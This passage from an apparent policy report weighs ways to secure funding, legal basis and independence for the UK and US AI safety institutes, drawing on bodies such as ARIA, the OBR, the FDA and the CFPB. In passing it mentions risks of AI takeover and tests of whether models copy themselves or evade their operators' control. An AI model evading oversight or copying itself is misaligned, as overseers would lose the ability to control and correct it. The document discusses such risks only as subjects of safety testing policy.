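The Tony Blair Institute's paper offers a British precedent in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body that was supposed to become independent but never did. The paper says this made the Centre less effective, but it doesn't show that staff toned anything down. Even so, a law that merely kept the UK institute open would leave its staff with an incentive to do that, because ministers could still cut its budget and replace its directors.

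### The right of elected governments to change course

The UK institute's scientists are unelected, and even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which admires the institute, wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable. If voters choose a party that considers the dangers of AI overblown, they can reasonably expect policy to change.

This is a weak objection to protecting an institute's findings. Voters can choose what their government does about a model that helps people make weapons, but an election can't settle whether the model helps. Ministers may need to keep dangerous details secret, but they don't need the power to change a result or withhold it because it is embarrassing.

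Reich argues that democracies need some public scientific bodies that are partly insulated from partisan politics. He compares them to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and accepts that no institution can escape politics completely.

The objection is stronger against protecting the institute's existence. A law that required a legislative vote to close it would move the decision from one minister to elected legislators, so voters would keep the final say. A British government with a majority could still close the institute within about a year. In the United States, 41 senators could block a closure that the President and majorities in both chambers had promised, so a fair American rule would let simple majorities decide.

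The case for democratic control is strongest for the institute's choice of tasks. Choosing between work on cyberattacks, images of child abuse and loss of human control depends partly on values, and scientists have no special authority over values. A law that fixed each task's share of the budget would prevent voters from changing priorities they are entitled to change.

Paul Winfree, who directed budget policy in Trump's first White House, made a democratic argument against writing the American institute into law. In National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), he complained that Congress had not created the institute or appropriated money for it, but the March 2024 spending act had provided up to $10 million. Reich recalls that the institute ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget.

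An act of Congress would have given the institute the authority it lacked, but Winfree opposed one because large AI companies were asking for it. He called their request "classic regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. The label doesn't fit well, because the institute had no power to regulate. But he had a point about dependence, since a permanent institute that gets models only through companies' goodwill would still need to please them. Congress could address that dependence by giving the institute firmer rights of access in the same law.

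### The start-up argument

The AI Security Institute says its leaders designed it "like a startup in the government", with the expertise and agility of a private company. Irving's account shows why that agility might help. Soon after he arrived, the institute set up one team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It later split the team into several because different risks needed different kinds of research. A law that prescribed the institute's teams would have made this harder.

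The institute also needed to hire quickly, because the candidates it wanted were used to starting a new job about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission agreed to approve whole classes of appointment within set limits, and allowed more once the institute had shown that it reported and monitored them properly. The commission calls this "earned autonomy".

But a statute, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, made that flexibility possible by letting the commission exempt appointments from open competition. The commission has since extended the new approach to other organizations. The institute could hire quickly because it was allowed to depart from ordinary rules, and it could have had the same permission if a law had established it.

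The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created by statute, is another counterexample. In a proposal for a national AI laboratory, quoted in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, the Tony Blair Institute recommended ARIA's legislation and funding as the model for giving the laboratory freedom. The institute warned that a "business-as-usual public lab" would fail and said the government should legislate if necessary to prevent that.

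The American center's record is a further reason to doubt that informality explains the British institute's success. The center has no founding statute either, yet it has fared much worse. The British institute had several times as much money and the support of successive prime ministers, which probably mattered more.

The start-up argument is still a good reason to keep a founding law short. Legislators who wrote hiring limits or office procedures into it could do more harm than the minister they were guarding against. A law also can't create the informal trust Irving describes, which officials gave the institute because it had produced results.

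### Fixing a mistaken picture of the risks

Rough (2026) points out in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that experts still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Winfree thought the American institute had already taken the wrong side in this disagreement. He cited Christiano's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that left most people dead, and called such thinking apocalyptic. If he was right, a law focused on that danger would keep the government spending money on a mistaken priority.

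A law could also understate a risk. In a September 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute wrote that frontier systems then posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks. Nineteen months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. The Tony Blair Institute had expected uncertainty and recommended leaving most technical details, including test methods and thresholds, out of the main legislation.

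The pace of change supports that advice. A government could plausibly take two years to plan and pass an amendment. At the doubling rate the institute reported in May, the cyber tasks models can complete would become about 28 times as long in that time. Narayan told Parliament that the most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend.

Administrative details can also go out of date. ControlAI proposed making the UK institute a regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government has since broken up that department.

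A broad legal purpose, such as measuring serious risks from advanced AI and reporting them, would avoid most of these problems. It would leave staff and ministers free to change the tests as they learned more. But somebody would still have to decide which risks were serious and which models were advanced. The Tony Blair Institute's paper calls "frontier AI" a poorly defined term. A government could use that vagueness to drop a subject without changing the law, so a broad purpose would protect the institute much more than its specific research.

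Reich said that it is "a feature, not a bug of democracy" for policy to lag behind new technology, because early rules may suit a version of the technology that no longer exists by the time the technology spreads. This argument is stronger against early regulation than against early testing, since an unnecessary rule burdens every company it covers, while an unnecessary test mostly wastes the tester's time. A government that waits to regulate also needs someone to tell it when waiting has become dangerous.

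### Other uses for the money

Some critics accept that public bodies need stable funding but would spend the institutes' money differently. When the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, Bhatti, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, proposed turning it into an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI (*UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*). She argued that China, France and the United States were concentrating on adoption, and that the institute's focus on narrow, extreme risks made it less relevant.

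This summer's incidents with AI agents weaken her claim about relevance. Britain already spends much more on adoption and computing than on the institute, so transferring £60 million a year to them would add little. Testing may also encourage adoption. The business committee says people will use AI widely only if they trust it, and cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. If the gain reached £38 billion, the institute would cover its planned cost by increasing it by only about a sixth of 1%, though nobody has shown that it has this effect.

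Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a compromise in which the institute would support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They warn against the institute leading the use of AI in public services. Their plan would still need "a conscious political decision" to widen the institute's mandate, and widening it would be easier if the law set a broad purpose rather than a detailed list of tasks.

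The argument for spending more on regulators is stronger. In 2024 the government had set aside £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for the safety institute to the end of the decade, according to the Tony Blair Institute. A safety institute can discover that a model gives dangerous advice, but only a regulator can make the company fix it. ControlAI would therefore give the safety institute regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute thought this would damage companies' trust in the safety institute, and preferred to increase regulators' funding and let them use the safety institute's expertise. Regulators would need much of that expertise anyway, so if the government closed the safety institute to pay for them, they would have to rebuild it themselves.

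The remaining alternative is to give the work to existing security agencies, as the Trump administration has partly done by assigning classified cyber tests to the NSA. Such agencies have secure facilities, experienced staff and budgets that politicians rarely cut. They are also well suited to tests that would reveal how to attack a particular target.

But The Star reports that the UK institute already works with Britain's security agencies while publishing its research. Its former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons for founding the institute: only governments had the secret knowledge needed for some tests, and the public needed evaluations from an accountable body. A secret agency would meet the first need better than the second. It would also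 be poorly suited to research on how AI manipulates people or affects society.

### A new government that doubts the main risk

A new government might take office believing that the institute has exaggerated the danger of humans losing control of AI. This possibility is worth planning for, since Irving himself says people disagree widely about how plausible that danger is. The government should be able to act on its belief quickly, but not destroy anything it couldn't rebuild if it turned out to be wrong.

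| What the government wants to do | When it should be able to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the institute's advice and say why | At once | Ministers are responsible for policy |
| Stop new hiring and grants for research on loss of control | At once | A later minister can restart them |
| Test new models for other dangers first | At once | Priorities depend partly on values |
| End existing research programs | After notice | Teams are slow to rebuild |
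| Remove loss of control from the institute's official tasks | After notice | Another body may need to take over the work |
| Make a large cut to the whole budget | After notice | A sudden cut would also damage unrelated work |
| Close the institute | Only by legislation | Closure is the hardest change to undo |
| Block findings for reasons other than security | Only by legislation | Ministers could otherwise hide evidence that they were wrong |

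A year's notice would give a parliamentary or congressional committee time to question both ministers and scientists. If research on loss of control took up a fifth of the institute's £60 million budget, delaying a justified cut by a year would cost at most £12 million. If the cut was a mistake, the year would give the institute time to show that, or give a university time to hire the team.

Giving a year's notice that a program will end can also backfire, because its researchers may leave within weeks. To keep their skills, the government would have to offer them other work at the institute.

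A skeptical government should also want a few inexpensive tests to continue. The results will support its skepticism if models keep failing to copy themselves or evade their operators' control, but if models start to succeed, ministers will need to know before the public does.

These rules would not have restricted Peter Kyle much in 2025. He could still have renamed the institute, created the crime team and stopped new tests for bias on the day of his speech. But he would have had to give notice before removing bias from the institute's tasks, and Parliament could have used that time to ask who else would test frontier models for bias. The UK government actually made its written statement to Parliament ten days after Kyle announced the change.

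The same rules should apply to a government that thinks the institute has understated the danger. Such a government could immediately order more tests for loss of control, but it would have to give notice before ending fraud research to pay for them, and it could not suppress reassuring results. Someone who would accept these limits only for skeptical governments is trying to entrench a view about AI risk, and the democratic objection fully applies to that.

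## What stable public funding would require

A rule requiring ministers to give a year's notice before a large cut protects an institute only if ministers can't ignore it. Governments have tried several ways to protect public bodies from sudden changes, and six existing bodies show how well these work. None of the six tests AI models, but all have faced the same kinds of decisions about money, leaders and tasks.

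| Body | Legal provision | Share of income protected | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain | A 2022 act bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years | None | No serious test yet |
| Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain | A 2011 act gives it full discretion over its forecasts | None, since the Treasury sets its grant | Ministers bypassed it in 2022 |
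| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain | An act lets it charge the firms it regulates | Almost all | It kept its income but dropped a disputed plan in 2025 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), US | Fee laws that Congress renews every five years | About half comes from fees, but Congress sets the amount each year | It lost staff in 2025 despite its fees |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), US | An act requires fees to cover nearly all its budget | 84% comes from fees, but Congress sets the budget | The President fired a commissioner and took control of its rules |
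| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), US | A 2010 act entitles it to money from the central bank | All its operating money, up to a cap | Congress cut the cap by 46%, and a third of the staff left |

### A founding law with duties

A founding law names a body, states its tasks and determines who can close it. Such a law strengthens the body's legal basis and, if the tasks are specific, its mission.

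ARIA, which funds risky research, has unusually clear protection against closure. The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* prevents ministers from dissolving it by regulation until February 2032. After that, a minister who wants to dissolve ARIA must consult it and win a vote in both Houses. When ministers introduced the bill, they said that ambitious research requires patience and that they wanted to give ARIA "long-term security", according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021).

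The ten-year rule restrains ministers but not Parliament. A government with a majority could pass a new act and close ARIA next year.

The act also lists activities that ARIA may carry out but does not require any of them. That suits an agency that chooses its own research, but an AI safety institute under a similar law could legally stop testing frontier models. An institute's founding law would have to require this testing.

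Legal duties matter because courts can enforce them. The CFPB, which regulates loans, credit cards and other consumer finance, has many such duties. In 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, tried to cut its staff from about 1,700 to 207, and the employees' union sued. Reuters reported in June 2026 that judges had stopped a later plan to immediately cut about two-thirds of the workforce (*US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*). A court order then froze mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

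The bureau is still open, but its staff fell by a third, from 1,758 employees in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 in late March 2026, before the lawsuits were over.

An AI institute might also struggle to find anyone to sue on its behalf. State governments went to court for the CFPB because it protects their residents' money. The US center has no customers, so few people could show a court that its closure had harmed them. Its employees could, but many may have little reason to sue because they could get better-paid jobs at AI companies before a judge ruled.

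### A multi-year ring-fenced budget

The UK institute has a four-year budget plan but apparently no ring-fence to stop officials from moving its money to other programs during the year. Even if one were added, the Chancellor could remove it at the next Spending Review.

Putting the sum into law gives it only limited protection. A 2015 act requires the British government to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027, without repealing the act. If the government misses the target, the act requires only that a minister explain why to Parliament.

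Congress can protect a US AI safety institute's funding by writing a spending law that sets a minimum for the institute instead of a maximum, and that lets the agency keep the money until it is spent. The second protection matters because most funding expires at the end of the fiscal year. In August 2025, the White House asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money expired before Congress had to decide. This tactic would not work on money without an expiry date.

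Congress can still take back money it has already granted. It used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported local radio and television stations, two years in advance, partly to keep politicians from punishing the corporation for its programs. In July 2025 Congress canceled all $1.1 billion of the advance funding, using a special procedure that let the Senate approve the cancellation with a simple majority, and the corporation shut down.

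The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is funded outside the annual budget process. Every quarter, its director requests money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which must pay up to a yearly cap. The congressional appropriations committees do not control this funding. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 7–2 in 2024.

Congress then lowered the cap in 2025 from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating costs, adjusted for rising pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025). That year's limit fell from $823 million to $446 million. Congress made the change through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority, so the 60 votes normally needed to repeal a law did not protect the bureau's income.

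Another weakness is that the director has to request the money, and Vought stopped requesting it. Justice Department lawyers supported him by arguing that the Federal Reserve could pay only out of profits, at a time when the Fed was making losses. Fortune (2025) reported that a judge called this a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau. Under court orders, the bureau requested $145 million for one quarter of fiscal 2026 and $75.8 million for the next.

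In September 2026 a federal court in Oregon ruled that Vought's refusal had been unlawful and that his successor must request the necessary funds, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) notes that two other judges had made similar decisions. Congress could have avoided the dispute by making the payments automatic, and a law for an AI institute should not let the institute's head refuse its money.

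### A levy or user fees

A levy moves the cost of a public body from taxpayers to an industry. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority raises more than £700 million a year through levies on the financial firms it regulates. A Chancellor who needs savings gains nothing by cutting its budget, because the Treasury doesn't pay for it.

Ministers can still influence what such a body does. In 2023 Parliament gave the FCA an additional objective of supporting the growth and international competitiveness of the British economy. In March 2025 the FCA dropped a plan to name more of the firms it was investigating, after months of objections from the industry and politicians. That month the government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator, which had its own founding law and levy, and give most of its work to the FCA.

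American fees offer less protection because Congress usually controls them through the same yearly bills as other spending. The FDA, which regulates medicines and much of the food supply, requested $6.8 billion for fiscal 2026, including $3.6 billion (53%) from fees, according to Mezher (2025), in *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition*. But Congress sets both the amount of fees the FDA may collect and its taxpayer funding in the agency's annual appropriation, as Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains.

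To keep the drug fees, the FDA must also spend at least as much taxpayer money on reviewing drugs as it did in 1997, adjusted for rising costs. This stops Congress from replacing public funding with the fees, but a large enough cut in public funding can make the agency lose its fees too. Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that staff feared the House's 2026 budget would force them to cut other work to meet such conditions.

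Fees did not protect the FDA's employees either. AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* reported that mass layoffs had hit many of the people who negotiate and run the fee programs. The four main programs expire at the end of September 2027 unless Congress renews them. The agency carried a reserve of $414 million in drug fees into fiscal 2026, enough for less than four months at the previous year's rate of spending.

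The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, depends on fees even more. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts its budget at $971.5 million, of which it must recover $818.8 million from the companies it oversees. Congress still decides the total. President Trump ordered the agency to cap what it charges for each review, so a company will know its maximum bill in advance, but the NRC will have to cover the extra cost if a review takes longer than expected.

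Fees can keep an agency's income stable while its workforce shrinks. The NRC's budget rose by $27.4 million in fiscal 2026, while the number of staff doing its main work was due to fall by about 121, mostly through resignations. The agency raised its hourly charge from $318 to $337 because its overheads were spread across fewer staff.

### What a levy would cost AI companies

Raising $100 million a year from OpenAI and Anthropic would take a levy of about 0.29% on their combined revenue of about $34 billion. OpenAI put its annualized revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February 2026.

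Those figures are several months old, and both companies have almost certainly grown since. Google, Microsoft and others would also have to pay on their AI sales. The two larger bases in the table are hypothetical and show how quickly the rate falls as the market grows.

| Combined yearly revenue | Rate that raises $100m | Rate needed if revenue halves | Yearly bill for a company with $10bn in sales, before any fall |
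|---|---|---|---|
| $34bn | 0.29% | 0.59% | $29m |
| $100bn | 0.10% | 0.20% | $10m |
| $200bn | 0.05% | 0.10% | $5m |

If revenue halved and the rate stayed the same, the levy would raise $50 million on any of these bases. An institute could not easily adjust to that, since most of its costs are salaries and computing contracts. It could build a reserve by charging a fifth more than it needed. After five years it would have saved $100 million, enough to cover the loss for two years.

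A better solution is for the law to fix the total and divide it among the companies by share of revenue. The NRC sets its annual fees in a similar way, starting from the sum it has to recover. If the industry's revenue halved, the rate would double and the institute would still receive $100 million. Even then, the companies would pay only 0.59% of their sales on the smallest of the three bases.

Britain would find a levy harder, because it could reasonably charge only for sales in Britain. If those make up 5% of the $34 billion, or $1.7 billion, a levy would have to take 4.7% of them to raise the UK institute's planned £60 million (about $80 million). On the $100 billion base, it would still have to take 1.6%. Britain already has a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over such taxes. A company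 could also respond to a high levy by delaying the launch of its newest models in Britain.

### Whether paying the tester gives companies influence over it

The usual objection to a levy is that a tester may go easy on the companies that pay for it. The FDA's experience gives this some support. The agency negotiates each five-year fee program with the drug industry before Congress votes on it. In February 2026, industry representatives asked why the agency had spent more fee money on payroll in a year of large staff cuts, according to RAPS, a society for medical regulation professionals. The question was reasonable, but an AI institute funded this way would be defending its salaries to the companies whose models it was about to test.

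AI companies would also have more influence than drug companies because there are so few of them. On the $34 billion base, OpenAI would pay 59% of the levy. If it moved some of its sales outside the law's reach, the other companies would have to pay more to keep the total the same. If it went bankrupt, their payments would have to more than double.

A levy at a fixed rate would also link the institute's income to sales of the models it tests, giving it a small incentive not to issue warnings. If a warning delayed a product and cost a company $1 billion in sales, the institute would lose about $3 million of its $100 million income. Fixing the total raised by the levy would remove this incentive, because a delay would change only each company's share.

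The institutes already depend on companies, which voluntarily supply models, computing credits and grants. A company that dislikes a finding can stop giving, but it can't legally stop paying a levy. A levy would therefore make an institute more independent than donations do, though less so than taxes. To limit companies' influence, legislators should set the total and have the tax authority collect it, so that the institute never negotiates with the payers. Taxpayers could also keep paying half of the budget. Then, if a fixed-rate levy lost half its yield, the institute would lose only a quarter of its income.

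### An arm's-length board with fixed terms

A government can limit political control of an institute by placing a board between the minister and the staff, and by appointing the director for a fixed term, which makes the director harder to replace over an unwelcome finding.

ARIA's board is only partly protected from ministers. Its chair appoints the chief executive, who can serve a term of up to five years and be reappointed once. The minister can veto an appointment or remove an executive only for reasons of national security. But the minister appoints the chair and can remove that person on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. A minister who wanted a different chief executive could replace the chair first and wait for the chief executive's term to end. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) also leaves ARIA subject to further instructions from the department, the Cabinet Office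 and the Treasury.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for Britain's economy and public finances, is a better model. The Chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The law also gives the OBR complete discretion over how it does its work, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial.

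In September 2022 the Truss government announced large tax cuts without commissioning a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The missing forecast added to a panic in financial markets, and Truss resigned within weeks. A 2024 act now requires the OBR to assess any policy of that size even if ministers don't ask. An AI institute's law would need a similar rule, so that ministers couldn't avoid a bad result by never requesting the test. But an institute couldn't count on a market reaction to protect it, because investors don't rely on its work as they do on forecasts of government borrowing.

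American law now offers directors much less protection. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Hanson said he was fired without cause and contrary to law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *With a new chair and full commission, NRC enters 2026* (2026) notes that he did not challenge the dismissal.

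Trump also required the White House to review the NRC's draft rules, and officials applied this even to the yearly rule that sets the agency's fees. In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), three current federal officials say the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. The administration says its changes will cut red tape and get reactors built faster. The NRC gets 84% of its budget from fees, but it still lost much of its independence in about a year.

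In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling probably also applies to dozens of other agencies led by boards or commissions. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which an AI institute does not share.

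The US center might still have a case for protecting its director from removal. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, but the center only tests models that companies choose to submit. That argument would be much weaker if Congress let the center demand models, so lawmakers may have to choose between giving the center a right of access and giving its director a secure job.

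Congress can still require the Senate to confirm a director, or require a minimum number of board members to be present before an agency acts. Such rules make it harder for a president to install a loyalist and act quickly. But they also let a president stop an agency from acting by leaving its seats empty.

### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would make it harder for officials to suppress findings or abandon a task unnoticed. It would protect the institute's mission and expose political control, but it would not directly affect its funding.

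ARIA must report on its work every year, and the minister must put the report before Parliament. Yearly reports are too infrequent for AI models, which companies replace every few months. A law could instead require an institute to publish a summary of each test within 60 days of a model's release. The director could leave out details that would help an attacker, but would have to record the reason and show the full version to a security-cleared legislative committee.

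Officials could comply with a law requiring the institute to publish summaries of its tests while still telling the public very little. They could write vague summaries, classify more of the work or order fewer tests. The law should therefore also require the institute to publish how many tests it finished and how many it withheld.

The duty could also apply to money. Congress requires the CFPB to post its funding requests to the Federal Reserve on its website and report them to committees. If a similar rule required the US center to publish its spending every quarter, people could see whether NIST was underspending its appropriation while there was still time to object.

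A company that shares a model voluntarily may stop if the institute has to publish every bad result, so a duty to publish would work best alongside a legal right of access to models. Without that right, the institute could give companies a short period to fix a flaw before publishing it, as security researchers commonly do.

### Protected hiring powers

An institute with its own hiring powers can recruit and pay specialists outside the normal rules for government employees. ARIA hires its own staff, who are not civil servants, and can take people on loan from other employers. The minister must still approve pay and could make ARIA uncompetitive by refusing raises.

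Legislators can do the same. One bill before the US Senate would probably cut CFPB employees' pay by moving them to the ordinary federal pay scale. The pending bill for the US center includes a cap on technical experts, which would also make hiring harder.

A stronger version of this device would put the pay range into law, adjust it for inflation, exempt the institute from government-wide hiring freezes and require notice before mass layoffs. Staff could still choose to leave. The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in the year after Trump took office, and about a third of those who left had accepted the administration's government-wide buyouts.

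Hiring powers help an institute get access to models, because companies share them more readily with skilled testers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November that Britain would have to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its abilities at the frontier of AI.

### Shared international funding

Several governments could pay into one fund for testing, so that no single minister could end it. The institutes' international network shares methods but apparently has no such fund. Members could contribute in proportion to national income and agree to give a year's notice before leaving.

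A shared fund would help small countries more than the network's two oldest members. If members paid in proportion to national income, the United States would pay nearly half, because it accounts for nearly half of the combined national income of the ten founding members. If it left, the others would have to almost double their payments or cut the work.

The World Health Organization had a year's notice before the United States, long its largest donor, left in January 2026. The notice gave it time to plan but did not replace the money. By the time the United States left, the organization had cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The United States also left without paying the dues that the organization said it owed.

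A shared fund also could not do all of an institute's work. Governments would be reluctant to let a joint staff see secret intelligence on weapons, and American companies might not be allowed to send unreleased models abroad. A fund is better suited to supporting open work, such as alignment research and shared testing software. If one member's institute closed, some of its researchers could continue their work on the fund's grants.

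### Matching the devices to the five parts of fragility

The table rates how much protection each device offers if legislators design it well. No device meaningfully protects more than three of the five parts.

| Device | Money | Legal basis | Mission | Political control | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law with duties | Little | Strong | Strong if the duties are specific | Some | Only if it compels companies |
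| Multi-year ring-fenced budget | Strong until the next review or cancellation | None | Little | Little | None |
| Levy or user fees | Strong in Britain, weaker where Congress sets the amount | None | None | Little | None |
| Board and fixed terms | None | None | Some | Strong in Britain, weak in the US | None |
| Duty to publish | Little | None | Some | Some | May reduce voluntary access |
| Protected hiring powers | Some, because pay is secure | None | None | Little | Some, indirectly |
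| Shared international funding | Some | Little | Some | Some | Little |

The UK institute's main weakness is that two or three ministers can change almost everything about it. A minimum package for Britain should therefore increase the number of people who must agree:

1. A short act would establish the institute, require it to test frontier models and report on serious risks, and let ministers close it only with a vote in both Houses.
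2. A Commons committee would have to consent to the director's appointment and dismissal, as with the OBR, and each term would last five years.
3. The Treasury would ring-fence at least the planned £60 million a year, and ministers would give a year's notice before a large cut.
4. The institute would have to publish its results on a timetable, including the number it withheld.

Britain can leave a levy out of this package. The institute has enough money at present, and a levy on British sales alone would need a high rate and could provoke the American government. New hiring powers can also wait because the institute already has exceptions from normal recruitment rules, though its act should preserve those exceptions.

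The US center's position is different, because many people can block its funding but one official can leave it unspent. It also has far less money. Its minimum package would be:

1. A statute would make testing frontier models a duty of the center and set no limit on the number of specialists it can hire.
2. Congress would replace "up to $10 million" with "no less than" the $27 million requested for 2027, and let the center keep the money until it was spent.
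3. The center would report its spending to the appropriations committees every quarter, and publish its results on a timetable.
4. The Commerce secretary would have to give Congress written reasons within days of removing a director.

The last item is weaker than the British rule because, after the Supreme Court's decision, Congress may not be able to do more. The pending House bill, apart from its hiring cap, would provide much of the first item. It can't provide the second because it only authorizes money.

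A levy would be the most useful addition to the American package. The center now competes with other NIST laboratories for a shrinking account. If fees covered most of its budget, Congress could expand it without taking as much from the other laboratories. Because the NRC charges fees, taxpayers pay only about $153 million of its $971.5 million budget. A levy would make the center cheaper to support, but Congress would still approve its total budget each year and could cut it.

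### What neither package can secure

A government with a majority in Parliament could repeal the whole British package in about a year, and elected governments should keep that power. The American package would be harder to repeal but easy to make ineffective. Congress could appropriate no money, as it did for the Office of Technology Assessment, or cancel money it had already granted. A president could appoint a director who had no interest in the work.

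Neither package can keep specialists who want to leave. The CFPB had a founding law, its own source of money and several court victories, but still lost a third of its employees. An institute of about 100 technical staff could lose the same share much more quickly, because a few dozen job offers from AI companies would be enough.

Access to models is the hardest part to secure. Congress could require American companies to submit their models, though this would somewhat reduce the director's independence. Parliament could require the same for models sold in Britain, but the business committee points out that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A company could decline to sell a model in Britain, or the White House could forbid it to share one. To reduce that risk, the UK institute would need an agreement with the American government,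 which a future president could abandon.
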